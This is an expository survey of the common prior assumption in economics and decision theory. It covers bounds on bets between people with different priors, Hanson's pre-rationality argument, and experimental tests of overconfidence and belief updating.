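Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* shows, however, that a small change in people's beliefs moves their closest priors only slightly apart. For two people, the *prior distance* is half the smallest total difference between one of Ada's priors and one of Ben's. When Ben gives ball 2 a probability of 1/2, the closest priors are (2/7, 2/7, 3/14, 3/14) for Ada and (2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 2/7) for Ben. They differ by 1/14 on each of balls 3 and 4, so the prior distance is 1/14.

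Hellman proves that the largest expected gain a bet can give both people in every state is the prior distance times half the range of its payments. The bet with payments of −9, 11, 15 and −13 has a range of 28, so the limit is 14 × 1/14 = 1, which is exactly what Ada and Ben each expect to gain. If Ben gave ball 2 a probability of 0.66, the prior distance would be only 1/398, and no bet with the same range could give both of them an expected gain of more than about 0.035 in every state. A small fee would then stop them betting. The prior distance is also the most that Ada's and Ben's probabilities for an event can differ by if those probabilities are common knowledge. When the distance is zero, the probabilities must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

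### Infinitely many states

The no-bet theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the ball can have any whole number from 0 upwards. Ada can tell all the numbers apart except 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Ben can tell them all apart except 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. When either of them can't tell two numbers apart, they consider them equally likely. A common prior would then have to make all the numbers equally likely, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity.

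Yet no bet with bounded payments can give both of them an expected gain of at least some fixed e in every state. Ada must receive at least e if the number is 0. For Ben to expect a gain of e when it is 0 or 1, Ada must pay him at least 3e if it is 1. She must then receive at least 5e if it is 2, and the payments keep growing by 2e at each step. If people will accept any positive expected gain, however small, a bet with bounded payments can work, such as one that pays Ada 1, −1.5, 1.75, −1.875 and so on. The theorem therefore depends on which bets one allows.

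In this example, probability escapes to infinity. Feinberg proved the no-bet theorem for infinite spaces that are compact, a condition that, roughly speaking, rules this out. Hellman studied spaces whose states can be numbered, as they can here, using *improper priors*, which are weights that may add up to infinity, such as a weight of 1 for every number. If there is no common prior, even an improper one, some bounded bet pleases everyone. If there is an improper common prior but no proper one, such a bet may or may not exist.

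*Charges and Bets*, by Hellman and Pintér, restores the theorem for all infinite spaces by allowing a more general kind of prior, called a *probability charge*. Ordinary probabilities must add up correctly over infinitely many separate events, but a charge needs to do so only over finitely many. For example, a charge can give each number a probability of 0, the even numbers 1/2 and all the numbers together 1. Some charge is compatible with both Ada's and Ben's beliefs, which explains why they can't find a bet that promises each of them a fixed gain.

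Another repair uses bets in which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain, which correspond to Morris's stricter definition. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, define a condition on beliefs that holds on any space exactly when no such bet exists, for both ordinary probabilities and charges. With finitely many states, it means that some common prior gives every cell a positive probability. With infinitely many states, no distribution or set of distributions can express the condition in general. In two of their examples, Ada's and Ben's sets of priors have the same points in common, but only one example allows such a bet. Hellman and Pintér therefore propose speaking of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior.

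### Beliefs up to a finite order

A type space specifies infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs, but a survey can ask about only finitely many, so it can fail to detect that people have no common prior. Suppose Ada gives high copper demand a probability of 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3, they have no private information, and all this is common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, they can't have a common prior. But for any finite number of levels, Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, constructs a type space that has a common prior and contains a state where Ada's and Ben's beliefs about demand and about each other match those in the example up to that level.

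For two levels, suppose someone draws a card from a deck of eight, each equally likely. Demand is high if the card is one of H1 to H4, and low if it is one of L1 to L4.

| Ada is left with | Her probability of high demand | Ben is left with | His probability of high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 or L1 | 2/3 | H1, L1 or L2 | 1/3 |
| H3, H4 or L2 | 2/3 | H2, L3 or L4 | 1/3 |
| L3 or L4 | 0 | H3 or H4 | 1 |

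If the card is H1, Ada gives high demand a probability of 2/3. Ben gives it 1/3 under all three cards she considers possible, so she knows his belief. Ben knows hers in the same way. The difference appears at the third level, where Ada doesn't know that Ben knows her belief. She thinks the card may be H2, in which case Ben would be left with H2, L3 and L4 and would think it likely that she was certain of low demand. Lipman doubles the number of cards to add each further level.

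The general theorem is that beliefs at a state in a finite type space fit a common prior up to every finite level if and only if it is common knowledge that nobody considers something possible that another person has ruled out. Snapshots of beliefs about the state were similarly easy to explain. Also asking people once what they think the others think, and so on to any finite depth, adds little unless someone has ruled out something that somebody else considers possible.

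This is consistent with the tests on joint distributions of posteriors, because Lipman matches the beliefs at particular states but not how often they occur. In the original situation, Ada is always at 2/3 and Ben is always at 1/3. An observer with a record of this could rule out a common prior, because Ada's and Ben's average beliefs differ. With the cards, they hold this pair of beliefs only half the time. A quarter of the time Ben is certain of high demand, and a quarter of the time Ada is certain of low demand, so both average 1/2. They know each other's beliefs only if the card is H1 or L1, which happens a quarter of the time. With enough cards to match N levels, the match occurs with probability 1/2^N.

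It is also consistent with the no-bet theorem, which requires common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Suppose Ada and Ben can trade a good worth 1 if demand is high and 0 if it is low. When the card is H1, both know that Ada values the good at 2/3 and Ben values it at 1/3, so both know that each expects to gain if Ben sells it to Ada at 1/2. But this is not common knowledge. Economists already knew that different priors can produce such apparent gains from trade, and that a lack of common knowledge can too. Lipman observed that these two results are the same.

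It also follows that beliefs with a common prior can match any beliefs up to any finite number of levels. This is consistent with Hellman and Samet's finding that common priors are rare, because they fix the list of states and what people can learn, while Lipman may add as many states as necessary. Lipman warns that people may act very differently in two situations even if their beliefs match up to many levels.

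### How often each set of beliefs occurs

An observer with both kinds of evidence knows what everyone believes about everyone else at every level, and how often each combination of these beliefs occurs. *Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade* (Corrao and Morris, 2021) gives conditions for such a record to fit a common prior. If the record also includes the outcomes, the condition is that everyone is calibrated about the others as well as about the state.

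For example, if Ada and Ben get separate reports that are each right two times in three, Ben's belief is 1/3 in 4/9 of the cases where Ada's is 2/3. If she thinks this happens half the time, her beliefs can't come from a common prior that matches the record, even if everyone's beliefs about demand are calibrated. A mediator could charge her 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 when Ben's belief is 1/3, and would profit by 1/18 on average. Corrao and Morris prove that the record fits a common prior exactly when an outsider can't profit on average from bets that people consider fair.

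If the observer knows the prior for demand but not the outcomes, the outsider needs another way to cover the bets. Corrao and Morris let the outsider buy one asset whose value depends only on demand and another whose value depends only on people's beliefs. The first is priced at its average value under the known prior, and the second at its average value in the observed record. The beliefs fit the prior if and only if no such pair of assets can cover a set of fair bets in every case and still leave the outsider with a sure profit. For a single person, this reduces to the martingale condition. If the observer sees only people's expectations about the state, the condition becomes the one that Arieli and colleagues found for trading schemes.

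Corrao and Morris use their theorem to calculate how often two people must be reasonably confident of the same thing. If an event has prior probability q, then for any p below 1/2 it must be common p-belief with probability at least

(q − 2p) / (1 − 2p).

Suppose Ada and Ben share a prior that gives high demand a probability of 0.9. Whatever private evidence they then receive, at least 80 percent of the time each will think high demand has a probability of at least 1/4, think there is a probability of at least 1/4 that the other thinks so, and so on without end. If this happened less than 80 percent of the time in the observer's record, their beliefs could not have come from that prior. An earlier bound, by Kajii and Morris in 1997, guarantees only 75 percent.

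## Does the lack of a common prior show that someone is irrational?

Suppose again that Ada gives high copper demand a probability of 2/3, Ben gives it 1/3, neither has any private information, and all this is common knowledge. They can't have a common prior. Whether one of them must be reasoning badly depends on whether rational people have to start from the same probabilities.

Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs, and Aumann cited this argument when he assumed equal priors in 1976. On this view, if Ada and Ben know exactly the same things and still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.

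Savage's 1954 theory of subjective probability leads to the opposite answer. Savage showed that if a person's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, the person acts as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. These requirements apply to each person separately, so they don't restrict how Ada's probabilities relate to Ben's. In a 1995 survey of the debate, Morris asks why everyone should have the same probabilities when economists let people have different tastes and Savage derives tastes and probabilities in the same way.

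Morris suggested that the strongest argument against common priors might be that they rule out too much. By Aumann's theorem, people who share a prior could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people often do.

### Where priors come from

Harsanyi's side holds that beliefs should differ only with information, but Savage's followers deny this, so the claim needs an argument. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) starts from what people can believe about how they got their priors. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you think that fleas sing, you would have a reason to drop the belief. Hanson suggests that it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because of the genes you happened to inherit.

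Standard models treat everyone's prior as fixed and commonly known, so they can't describe beliefs about what other priors people might have had. Hanson adds a *pre-prior* for each person, which is a probability distribution over both the state and who gets which prior. Let q_i be the pre-prior of person i, and let p_1 to p_n be the priors that people end up with. Person i is *pre-rational* if, for every event E,

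q_i(E | p_1, …, p_n) = p_i(E).

In other words, if Ada started from her pre-prior and learned which prior everyone had, she would give each event the probability that her own prior gives it. This must hold for every assignment of priors she considered possible, not just the actual one. Only her own prior appears on the right, so once she knows her own prior, also learning Ben's would not change the probability she gives the event.

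Suppose Ada and Ben are siblings, and chance decides which of them inherits a gene for optimism. The optimist has a prior of 2/3 for high copper demand, and the other sibling, a pessimist, has a prior of 1/3. If inheritance has nothing to do with copper, Ada should consider high demand equally likely whether she is the optimist or the pessimist. But pre-rationality requires her pre-prior to give high demand a probability of 2/3 if she is the optimist and 1/3 if she is the pessimist. In general, if Ada thinks that swapping her prior with Ben's would leave the chance of an event unchanged, pre-rationality requires the two priors to agree about that event.

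Ada can be pre-rational and keep her optimism only if she thinks the gene tends to go to her when demand is high and to Ben when demand is low. If each is equally likely to get it, her pre-prior gives high demand a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. Given high demand, her probability of being the optimist is then (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. By the same calculation, Ben's probability of being the optimist given low demand is also 2/3. Ben must believe the reverse, so they disagree about where their priors came from.

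Getting from pre-rationality to a common prior takes two more assumptions. The first is that Ada thinks the swap could have happened. Hanson doesn't require people to share a pre-prior, so if Ada and Ben both give the swap no chance, her pre-prior can assign high demand a probability of 2/3 while his assigns it 1/3, and both can be pre-rational. The second is the factual assumption that the process that distributes priors is unrelated to the subjects people disagree about. Hanson defends this for genes by pointing out that Mendel's rules apply equally to siblings, and he thinks standard theories of how children pick up their culture offer little support for exceptions. People learn such facts only during their lives, so Hanson also allows both sides of the equation to be conditional on background information.

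Wei Dai objected with the example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that other coins land heads more often if the programmer's coin landed heads. According to *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Dai took this to mean that pre-rationality assumes a rational creator. Hanson replied that it only requires you to consider the information in how you were created. The robot should then conclude that its prior is arbitrary and change it.

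Dai's more serious complaint is that the condition doesn't tell the robot what to change its prior to. The robot breaks no law of probability and maximises its expected utility, so its own beliefs give it no reason to change its prior. Someone who inherited optimism might adopt the average prior of the species, but a commenter on the post saw no reason to trust that average more than one's own prior. Hanson answered that it is too much to ask at once for a method of becoming fully rational from any starting point. In *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, Dai considers a possible motive for two AI systems with different priors to change them. If their situations are symmetric, each might reason that if it moves towards the other's beliefs, the other will move towards its own, and that both could gain by their own standards.

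*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* also asks why a condition on pre-priors should bind anyone, given that nobody has a pre-prior. Someone who accepts only Savage's requirements can reject Hanson's without contradiction. Hanson's argument still challenges anyone who admits that chance gave them their prior and has no reason to think chance favoured them.

### When there was never a time before the evidence

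Aumann (1987) assumed a common prior and argued that anyone with a Bayesian view of the world must accept a notion of equilibrium in which each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that the argument fails on either of two readings of the model. If the states merely describe what people now believe about the world and each other, there was no earlier stage at which anyone held the prior, so it is unclear what sharing one would mean. If there was such a stage, Gul considers the model "distinctively non-Bayesian", partly because it requires people to assign probabilities to their own actions.

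Guarino and Tsakas (2021) discuss a related difficulty that arises when the states include what each player does. A common prior can then make Ada's beliefs about Ben depend on which strategy she chooses, even though she learns nothing about him by choosing it.

Aumann replied to Gul in the same year. According to Hanson's summary, Aumann held that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This is also Harsanyi's view, and it gives a reason to want a common prior. The argument is harder to apply when people have never had the same information. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, notes the objection that everyone receives different sensory data from birth and interprets it differently.

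One can avoid the earlier stage altogether by defining a common prior through present beliefs, as the no-bet theorem does. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, responded to a draft of Gul's comment in this way, using Gul's own example. Ada knows whether it is raining. Ben doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Ada doesn't know which, and considers both equally likely. All this is common knowledge. Now consider a contract with these payments:

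| | Ben gives rain 0.4 | Ben gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Ada values the contract at 0.11 whether or not it is raining. Ben values it at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 in one case and 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.12 in the other. Both valuations are therefore common knowledge, and they differ, so Ada and Ben have no common prior. Aumann's original theorem is not enough to show this, because there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge.

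For two people, this answers Gul's question about meaning. Lacking a common prior means that they openly disagree now about the expected value of something. A corresponding mathematical condition exists for larger groups, but Bonanno and Nehring doubt that it is as natural.

Bonanno and Nehring's basic condition is also weaker than what Aumann needed in 1987. Suppose one person knows how to spell "Harsanyi", while the other thinks it is "Harsaniy" and wrongly believes that they both think so. These two have a common prior in the weak sense, because they share a prior that gives the misspelling probability 1 and the actual situation probability 0. To get a prior strong enough for results like Aumann's, Bonanno and Nehring must add that nobody's beliefs are mistaken and that this is common belief. Even the strong version only defines what it means to share a prior. Ada and Ben can disagree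 about the contract without violating any of Savage's requirements.

Hellman, following Morris, shows that a model without common priors can't explain just anything. The worry that it could is a practical reason economists also give for assuming common priors. For any two people whose states are all connected, he chooses a prior for each so that averaging Ben's possible posteriors with the weights in Ada's prior gives Ben's prior, and vice versa. Listed row by row as in the table, these priors are (0.225, 0.225, 0.275, 0.275) for Ada and (0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.25) for Ben. If both people's valuations of a contract are common knowledge, the valuations differ by exactly as much as they would under these two priors, which is 0.01 in this example.

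### Sharing a prior and still disagreeing

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman argues that Morris's argument from public disagreement has a gap. Lederman wants to defend the *Uniqueness Thesis*, the philosophical view, related to Harsanyi's, that a body of evidence makes only one attitude to each proposition fully rational. Scientists who have argued for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, seem to know each other's opinions and still disagree rationally. Lederman replies that they might disagree in this way even with a common prior, because Aumann's proof makes several assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out.

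One of these is common knowledge that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. In Lederman's example, which we can picture as a roll of a fair die, Arnheim learns whether the number is at most 3, and Diotima learns whether it is at most 2. The number is 1, and each works out the probability that it is 1 or 6. Both update correctly, but Arnheim is left with three possible numbers and says 1/3, while Diotima is left with two and says 1/2.

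If the number were 3 or more, Diotima should say 1/4. But in that case she would irrationally give 6 a probability of 1/2, and 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 1/6 each, so she would still say 1/2. She therefore says 1/2 and Arnheim says 1/3 whatever the number is, and this is common knowledge.

Aumann's proof averages each person's posteriors over every situation that matters for common knowledge, and requires each posterior to be correct. If Diotima always updated properly, her average would be 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, the same as Arnheim's. So the theorem depends on people following Bayes' rule even in situations that haven't occurred. Without that assumption, two people can share a prior, update correctly in the actual situation and still openly disagree, because one of them can't rule out that the other would have made a mistake.

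Lederman admits that this example has limited force, because if Arnheim and Diotima commonly knew that both were rational, they would know that neither could make such a mistake. So the example shows that the theorem requires common knowledge of rationality, not just rationality. Lederman's other examples are meant to show that even such common knowledge may not be enough.

In one example, it is common knowledge between two people that they share a prior and update it correctly, but not which prior they share. They openly hold probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. This can be rational if the right prior depends on unknown physical laws or is as hard to work out as difficult mathematics.

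In another example, an experimenter picks one of six rectangles at random. Their dimensions in centimetres, height by width, are 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11. Clarisse sees the rectangle from a distance and can't rule out any that is within 0.6 centimetres of it in both height and width. Walter sees nothing. Each estimates the probability that the rectangle is one of the four that aren't 10.5 centimetres wide. Walter says 2/3. If the rectangle is one of those four, Clarisse is left with that one and one of the other two, so she says 1/2. If it is one of the other two, she is left with both of those and two of the four, so she again says 1/2. The sets of rectangles she can be left with overlap, whereas Aumann's proof requires sets that don't.

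The most familiar case is probably a person who thinks someone else may be wrong. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with a probability of 1/2 that a new mine will open. Ben then becomes certain that it will open, and he would have become certain whether or not it was going to. Ada knows this and stays at 1/2. If the mine does open, neither has believed anything false. They disagree because Ada allows for the possibility that Ben updated on something untrue.

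These examples matter for the tests on beliefs about beliefs. An observer with a full description of Arnheim's and Diotima's possible beliefs would find no common prior in the sense those tests require. When the number is in the upper half, Arnheim considers 4 and 6 equally likely, but Diotima would consider 6 three times as likely as 4. If the number is actually 1, the observer has detected an error that Diotima would make with other numbers but hasn't made. A long record of their beliefs is different, because the other numbers would come up too and Diotima would actually make the error.

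### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose an observer's record shows Ada at 2/3 and Ben at 1/3 every year. There are at least four ways this could happen.

| Explanation | How it could produce the record | Has anyone broken Bayes' rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors | Ada starts at 2/3 and Ben at 1/3, and neither learns anything | No |
| A false model of the signals | Both start at 1/2 and think that their separate reports are each right two times in three. In fact Ada's always reads "high" and Ben's always reads "low" | No |
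| Errors in updating | Both start at 1/2 and read a report they know to be worthless, but Ada moves up and Ben moves down | Yes |
| Misreported beliefs | Both are at 1/2, but Ada sells copper and talks demand up, while Ben buys it and talks demand down | No |

Someone who agrees with Harsanyi would also find fault with the different priors, and Hanson would want to know how Ada and Ben got them. The observer can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right. It would help to ask Ada and Ben for their beliefs before any report arrives. Ada would already say 2/3 if the explanation is different priors, but 1/2 if it is a false model. This test would not catch someone who misreports their beliefs both times.

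The observer has a further problem when inferring beliefs from people's choices instead of their statements. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so different combinations of the two can predict the same choices. Ada will act the same way if she gives high demand a probability of 1/2 but cares 4/3 as much about what happens when demand is high and 2/3 as much about what happens when it is low. Hanson mentions this trick in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, but objects that calling an event unlikely is different from saying that you care less about it.

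Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, obtains a similar result by changing players' attitudes to risk. In these games, each player has private information, called a type, and beliefs about the other players' types. Liu starts with an equilibrium among players who care only about their expected losses and whose beliefs may have no common prior. Liu shows that the same strategies are also an equilibrium among cautious players with a common prior that gives every combination of types a positive probability.

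A cautious player in this sense considers a set of probability distributions and judges each strategy by the one that gives it the largest expected loss. Suppose Ada gives a probability of 2/3 to Ben's having good news, and her chosen strategy loses 3 if he has it and nothing otherwise. Her expected loss is 2. If the common prior gives Ben's good news a probability of 1/2, we can treat Ada as considering every probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The worst for her strategy is 2/3, which again gives an expected loss of 2. Every other strategy had an expected loss of at least 2 under her original belief, and considering more probabilities can't lower its largest expected loss, so she has no reason to switch.

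This works for any beliefs, so finding such a description is not evidence that people share a prior. The set of probabilities also has to fit the strategy. If Ada instead lost 3 when Ben had bad news, the worst case between 1/2 and 2/3 would be 1/2, making her expected loss 1.5 instead of 1. We would then need a different set, such as the probabilities from 2/3 to 1. Liu's result therefore redescribes people's actions, not their beliefs. Ada still believes with probability 2/3 that Ben had good news.

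## What have tests on real beliefs found?

In a 1981 survey by Svenson, 77 percent of a group of Swedish drivers rated themselves as safer than the group's median driver. At most half of a group can be safer than its median, so psychologists have usually taken such answers as evidence of overconfidence. But Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that Bayesians with a common prior could give these answers, and that a count of people who rate themselves above average can't by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

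### Rating yourself above average

Suppose there are equal numbers of good, middling and poor drivers. In their first year, poor drivers cause an accident with probability 4/5 and middling drivers with probability 2/5, while good drivers never do. At first, nobody knows what kind of driver they are. By the end of the year, 3/5 of them have had no accident, and each of these is a good driver with probability

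(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9.

Three fifths of all drivers correctly reason that they are probably in the top third, with a probability of 5/9. The others know they are not. The average probability is 3/5 × 5/9 = 1/3, which matches the share of drivers who are in the top third.

On difficult tasks, most people rate themselves below average. An earlier version of the paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), explains both this pattern and the opposite one on easy tasks with the example of a group of nine native English speakers and one recent arrival from Haiti. Each can bet on finishing in the top half of the group in a vocabulary test. If the test is in English, each native English speaker has a 5/9 chance and should accept the bet at even odds. If it is in Haitian Creole, each has a 4/9 chance and should decline.

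In these examples, each person has a separate state, which is their own rank. Under the common prior, everyone starts out equally likely to have any rank. This avoids the problem of a crowd with a single outcome, because exactly 30 percent of a population is always in the top 30 percent. In a large group, the probabilities that people give to being in the top share y must therefore average y. If a share x of the group each gives this a probability of at least q, they contribute at least qx to the average, so

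qx ≤ y.

When people place themselves by the median of their beliefs, those who claim to be in the top share y believe this with a probability of at least 1/2. If their beliefs fit a common prior, at most 2y of the group can make this claim. For example, 60 percent can place themselves in the top 30 percent if everyone in the top 30 percent and an equal number of the others get good news. Benoît and Dubra prove that a full set of placements fits a common prior exactly when it stays within this limit at the top of the ranking and the matching limit at the bottom.

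In Svenson's survey, the Swedish answers about safety pass the test, but the American answers about safety and skill don't. The limit is 40 percent for each question, yet at least half of the Americans placed themselves among the safest 20 percent of drivers, and 46 percent among the most skilful 20 percent. However, only about 40 Americans answered each question, so the six-point excess for skill is less than one standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a sample.

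*We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the survey with 1,203 American online workers. About a third of them answered each question on Svenson's original scale. The table compares their answers and the Swedish ones with Benoît and Dubra's limits.

| Claimed position | Limit | Swedish, safety | American 2019, safety | American 2019, skill |
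|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 20% | 5.7% | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Top 20% | 40% | 22.9% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| Top 30% | 60% | 51.4% | 70.7% | 60.7% |
| Top 40% | 80% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 76.7% |

The share of people who placed themselves in the top 30 percent for safety is more than four standard errors above the limit. For skill, the share is above the limit by much less than one standard error. On a second scale, which had a separate answer for "average", 69 percent placed themselves in the top 30 percent for safety and 52 percent for skill. The ratings of skill therefore fit a common prior, but the ratings of safety don't.

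A defender of Bayesian updating could reply that these people compared themselves with all drivers in their state, not with each other, so they might really be safer than most. The defender could also reply that they may not have reported medians. Benoît and Dubra prove that any set of placements fits a common prior if people report their expected skill instead. For example, if one driver in 200 is superb and the rest are equally ordinary, someone who knows nothing about their own driving has an expected skill slightly above ordinary, which is better than 199 drivers in 200.

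The limits also apply only to large groups. Benoît and Dubra show that two firms with a common prior can both think they are probably the more skilled one, contrary to what Camerer wrote in 1997. Suppose the more skilled firm always passes a test, the other passes half the time, and each sees only its own result. Half the time both pass, and each then gives itself a 2/3 probability of being the more skilled.

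### Comparing beliefs with scores

An observer can rule out more by learning people's actual ability. In *Overconfidence and Social Signalling* (2013), Burks, Carpenter and colleagues tested whether Bayesian updating from a common prior, with truthful answers, could explain how people rated themselves. An earlier version, *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (2010), describes a study of 1,063 trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest. They took a numeracy test, and 1,016 of them also took an IQ test. Each trainee guessed which fifth of their session their score would fall in, and earned two dollars for a correct guess. Well over 60 percent placed themselves in one of the top two fifths.

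A trainee who wants the two dollars names the fifth they think they are most likely to be in. If trainees' beliefs are right on average, at least as many of those who name the middle fifth must belong to it as to any other fifth. But in the numeracy test, 40 percent of trainees from the lowest fifth named the middle fifth, compared with 27 percent from the second lowest and 18 percent from the middle fifth itself.

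To allow for chance, Burks and colleagues found the proportions that best fitted the data while meeting this condition, then simulated 100,000 samples from them. The probability of a fit as bad as that of the real data was 0.005 for the IQ test and 0.001 for the numeracy test.

The result doesn't show which assumption failed. Burks and colleagues suspect that people's answers reflect a wish to impress others. Among trainees who scored below the median on a personality scale for social dominance, 33 percent said they were in the top fifth for IQ, compared with 55 percent of those above the median. The true share was 20 percent in both groups. The overclaiming could be deliberate, in which case a defender of Bayes' rule can drop the assumption that people answer truthfully, but it could also be a real bias in judgement.

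Another theory is that people stop looking for evidence once they think well of themselves. This can't explain the failed test, because Bayesians would take into account the evidence they hadn't looked for. The theory also predicts that confident trainees would avoid learning their results, but they were more likely than other trainees to ask for them.

*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) reports two experiments with larger rewards. In the first, 129 people chose among bets, each with a ten-dollar prize, before taking an easy quiz of 20 logic and maths questions.

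- 74 percent preferred to bet on finishing in the top half rather than take a 50 percent chance of the prize. A common prior allows any share here.
- 51.9 percent preferred to bet on finishing in the top 30 percent rather than take a 50 percent chance. The limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.
- 64.3 percent preferred to bet on finishing in the top half rather than take a 60 percent chance. The limit is 0.5/0.6, or 83.3 percent.

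The bets alone therefore fit a common prior. But at least half of the people who bet on the top 30 percent should have finished there, and only 32.8 percent did. Even under the Bayesian model that makes such a result most likely, the chance of a share this low is below 1 percent. Of those who turned down the 60 percent chance, 54.9 percent finished in the top half. This also falls short of the expected 60 percent or more, but a gap of that size could easily be luck.

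In the second experiment, 74 students stated the probability that they would score in the top half on a similar quiz. The computer then drew a probability at random. If this number was lower than the student's, the student won ten dollars for scoring in the top half. Otherwise, the student won ten dollars with the probability drawn. Under this *matching probabilities* method, people who care only about the money do best by answering truthfully.

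The students' answers averaged 67.2 percent. They should have averaged 50 percent, or at most 52 percent because students could choose only even numbers and rounding up was their best choice. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves an average 71 percent chance of success, and 71 percent of them succeeded. Those with three or four correct answers gave themselves 68 or 69 percent, but only about 40 percent succeeded.

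*A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, reached the opposite conclusion, that a rational model could produce the data. In the 2013 version, the data still pass the tests that use only the number of confident people. The failures come from tests that use people's scores or the average of their stated probabilities.

Benoît and colleagues discuss a possible defence, which is that everyone takes the same quiz and so they can all be wrong about it. If people have good reason to think a quiz measures logical ability, but its scores turn out to be arbitrary, only 30 percent of those who bet that they will score in the top 30 percent will succeed, even if they judged their own ability perfectly. Rational people may also know that some quizzes are poor measures, but not that this is one of them. Their beliefs would be right on average over many quizzes, but the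 experimenter has tried only one. Benoît and colleagues told people how others had scored, which helps them judge how hard the quiz is but not what it measures.

Weak incentives are another problem. In the second experiment, a student who overstated their chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, and some people may gladly pay that to bet on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) measured this preference by having people choose between betting on themselves in one task and in another. Because both options were bets on themselves, they had less reason to exaggerate.

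With this method, people gave themselves an average 54 percent chance of finishing in the top half. With matching probabilities, they overstated their beliefs by 18 percent. The paper concludes that deliberate overstatement accounts for at least 68 percent of what researchers would normally measure as overconfidence. If the 74 students exaggerated by the same proportion, their true average belief was about 57 percent, which is much closer to what a common prior requires.

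### How much beliefs should move

Augenblick and Rabin's test requires neither scores nor any knowledge of the evidence. The observer needs only to follow someone's probability for a yes-or-no event over time. Let x be the person's current probability and x′ the next one. We can measure their uncertainty by x(1 − x), which is greatest at 1/2 and zero when they are certain. Expanding the terms shows that

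(x′ − x)² − [x(1 − x) − x′(1 − x′)] = (2x − 1)(x − x′).

Under the martingale condition, x′ equals x on average, whatever x is, so the right-hand side averages zero. The expected squared movement in a Bayesian's belief therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, at each step and over any number of steps.

For example, Ada starts at 1/2, with an uncertainty of 1/4. The first of her two reports on copper demand, which is right two times in three, moves her to 2/3 or 1/3, a squared movement of 1/36. Her uncertainty falls to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, also a change of 1/36.

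As before, if she is at 2/3, the second report takes her to 4/5 with probability 5/9 and otherwise back to 1/2. Her uncertainty is then 4/25 or 1/4. The two sides are no longer equal in each case, but they are equal on average:

- squared movement: 5/9 × 4/225 + 4/9 × 1/36 = 1/45
- reduction in uncertainty: 2/9 − (5/9 × 4/25 + 4/9 × 1/4) = 1/45

A single history of beliefs can sometimes cast doubt on Bayesian updating. If a Bayesian starts at 1/2 and eventually learns the answer, their total squared movement averages 1/4, so it reaches 5 or more at most one time in twenty. Twenty swings between 1/4 and 3/4 would add up to 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31.

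No single history of beliefs has too little movement to be consistent with Bayesian updating. For example, if a belief rises from 1/2 to 1 in tiny steps, the sum of its squared changes is close to zero. A Bayesian's belief can still follow this path half the time, if at each step there is a small chance that it drops to 0 instead.

With many histories, an observer can compare the average movement in beliefs with the average fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than three thousand forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable personal trait. Excess movement can result from either overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to what one already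 believed.

Augenblick and Rabin also tested an algorithm that estimates the home team's chance of winning during a baseball game. For games from 2006 to 2010, its probabilities moved slightly too little. After removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise, they found that prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by almost exactly the right amount.

The test depends on people knowing how often each kind of evidence arrives. Suppose Ada's reports are coin tosses, but she thinks each is right two times in three. After a "high" report, the second report is as likely to take her back to 1/2 as up to 4/5. Over the two reports, her average squared movement is 91/1800 and her average reduction in uncertainty is 81/1800. Her movement is 12 percent too large, even though she follows Bayes' rule. A defender can explain the forecasters' 20 percent in the same way, since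 Molavi's theorem allows for almost any false model. The forecasters were also all following the same 300 events, so a few surprises could have affected thousands of them.

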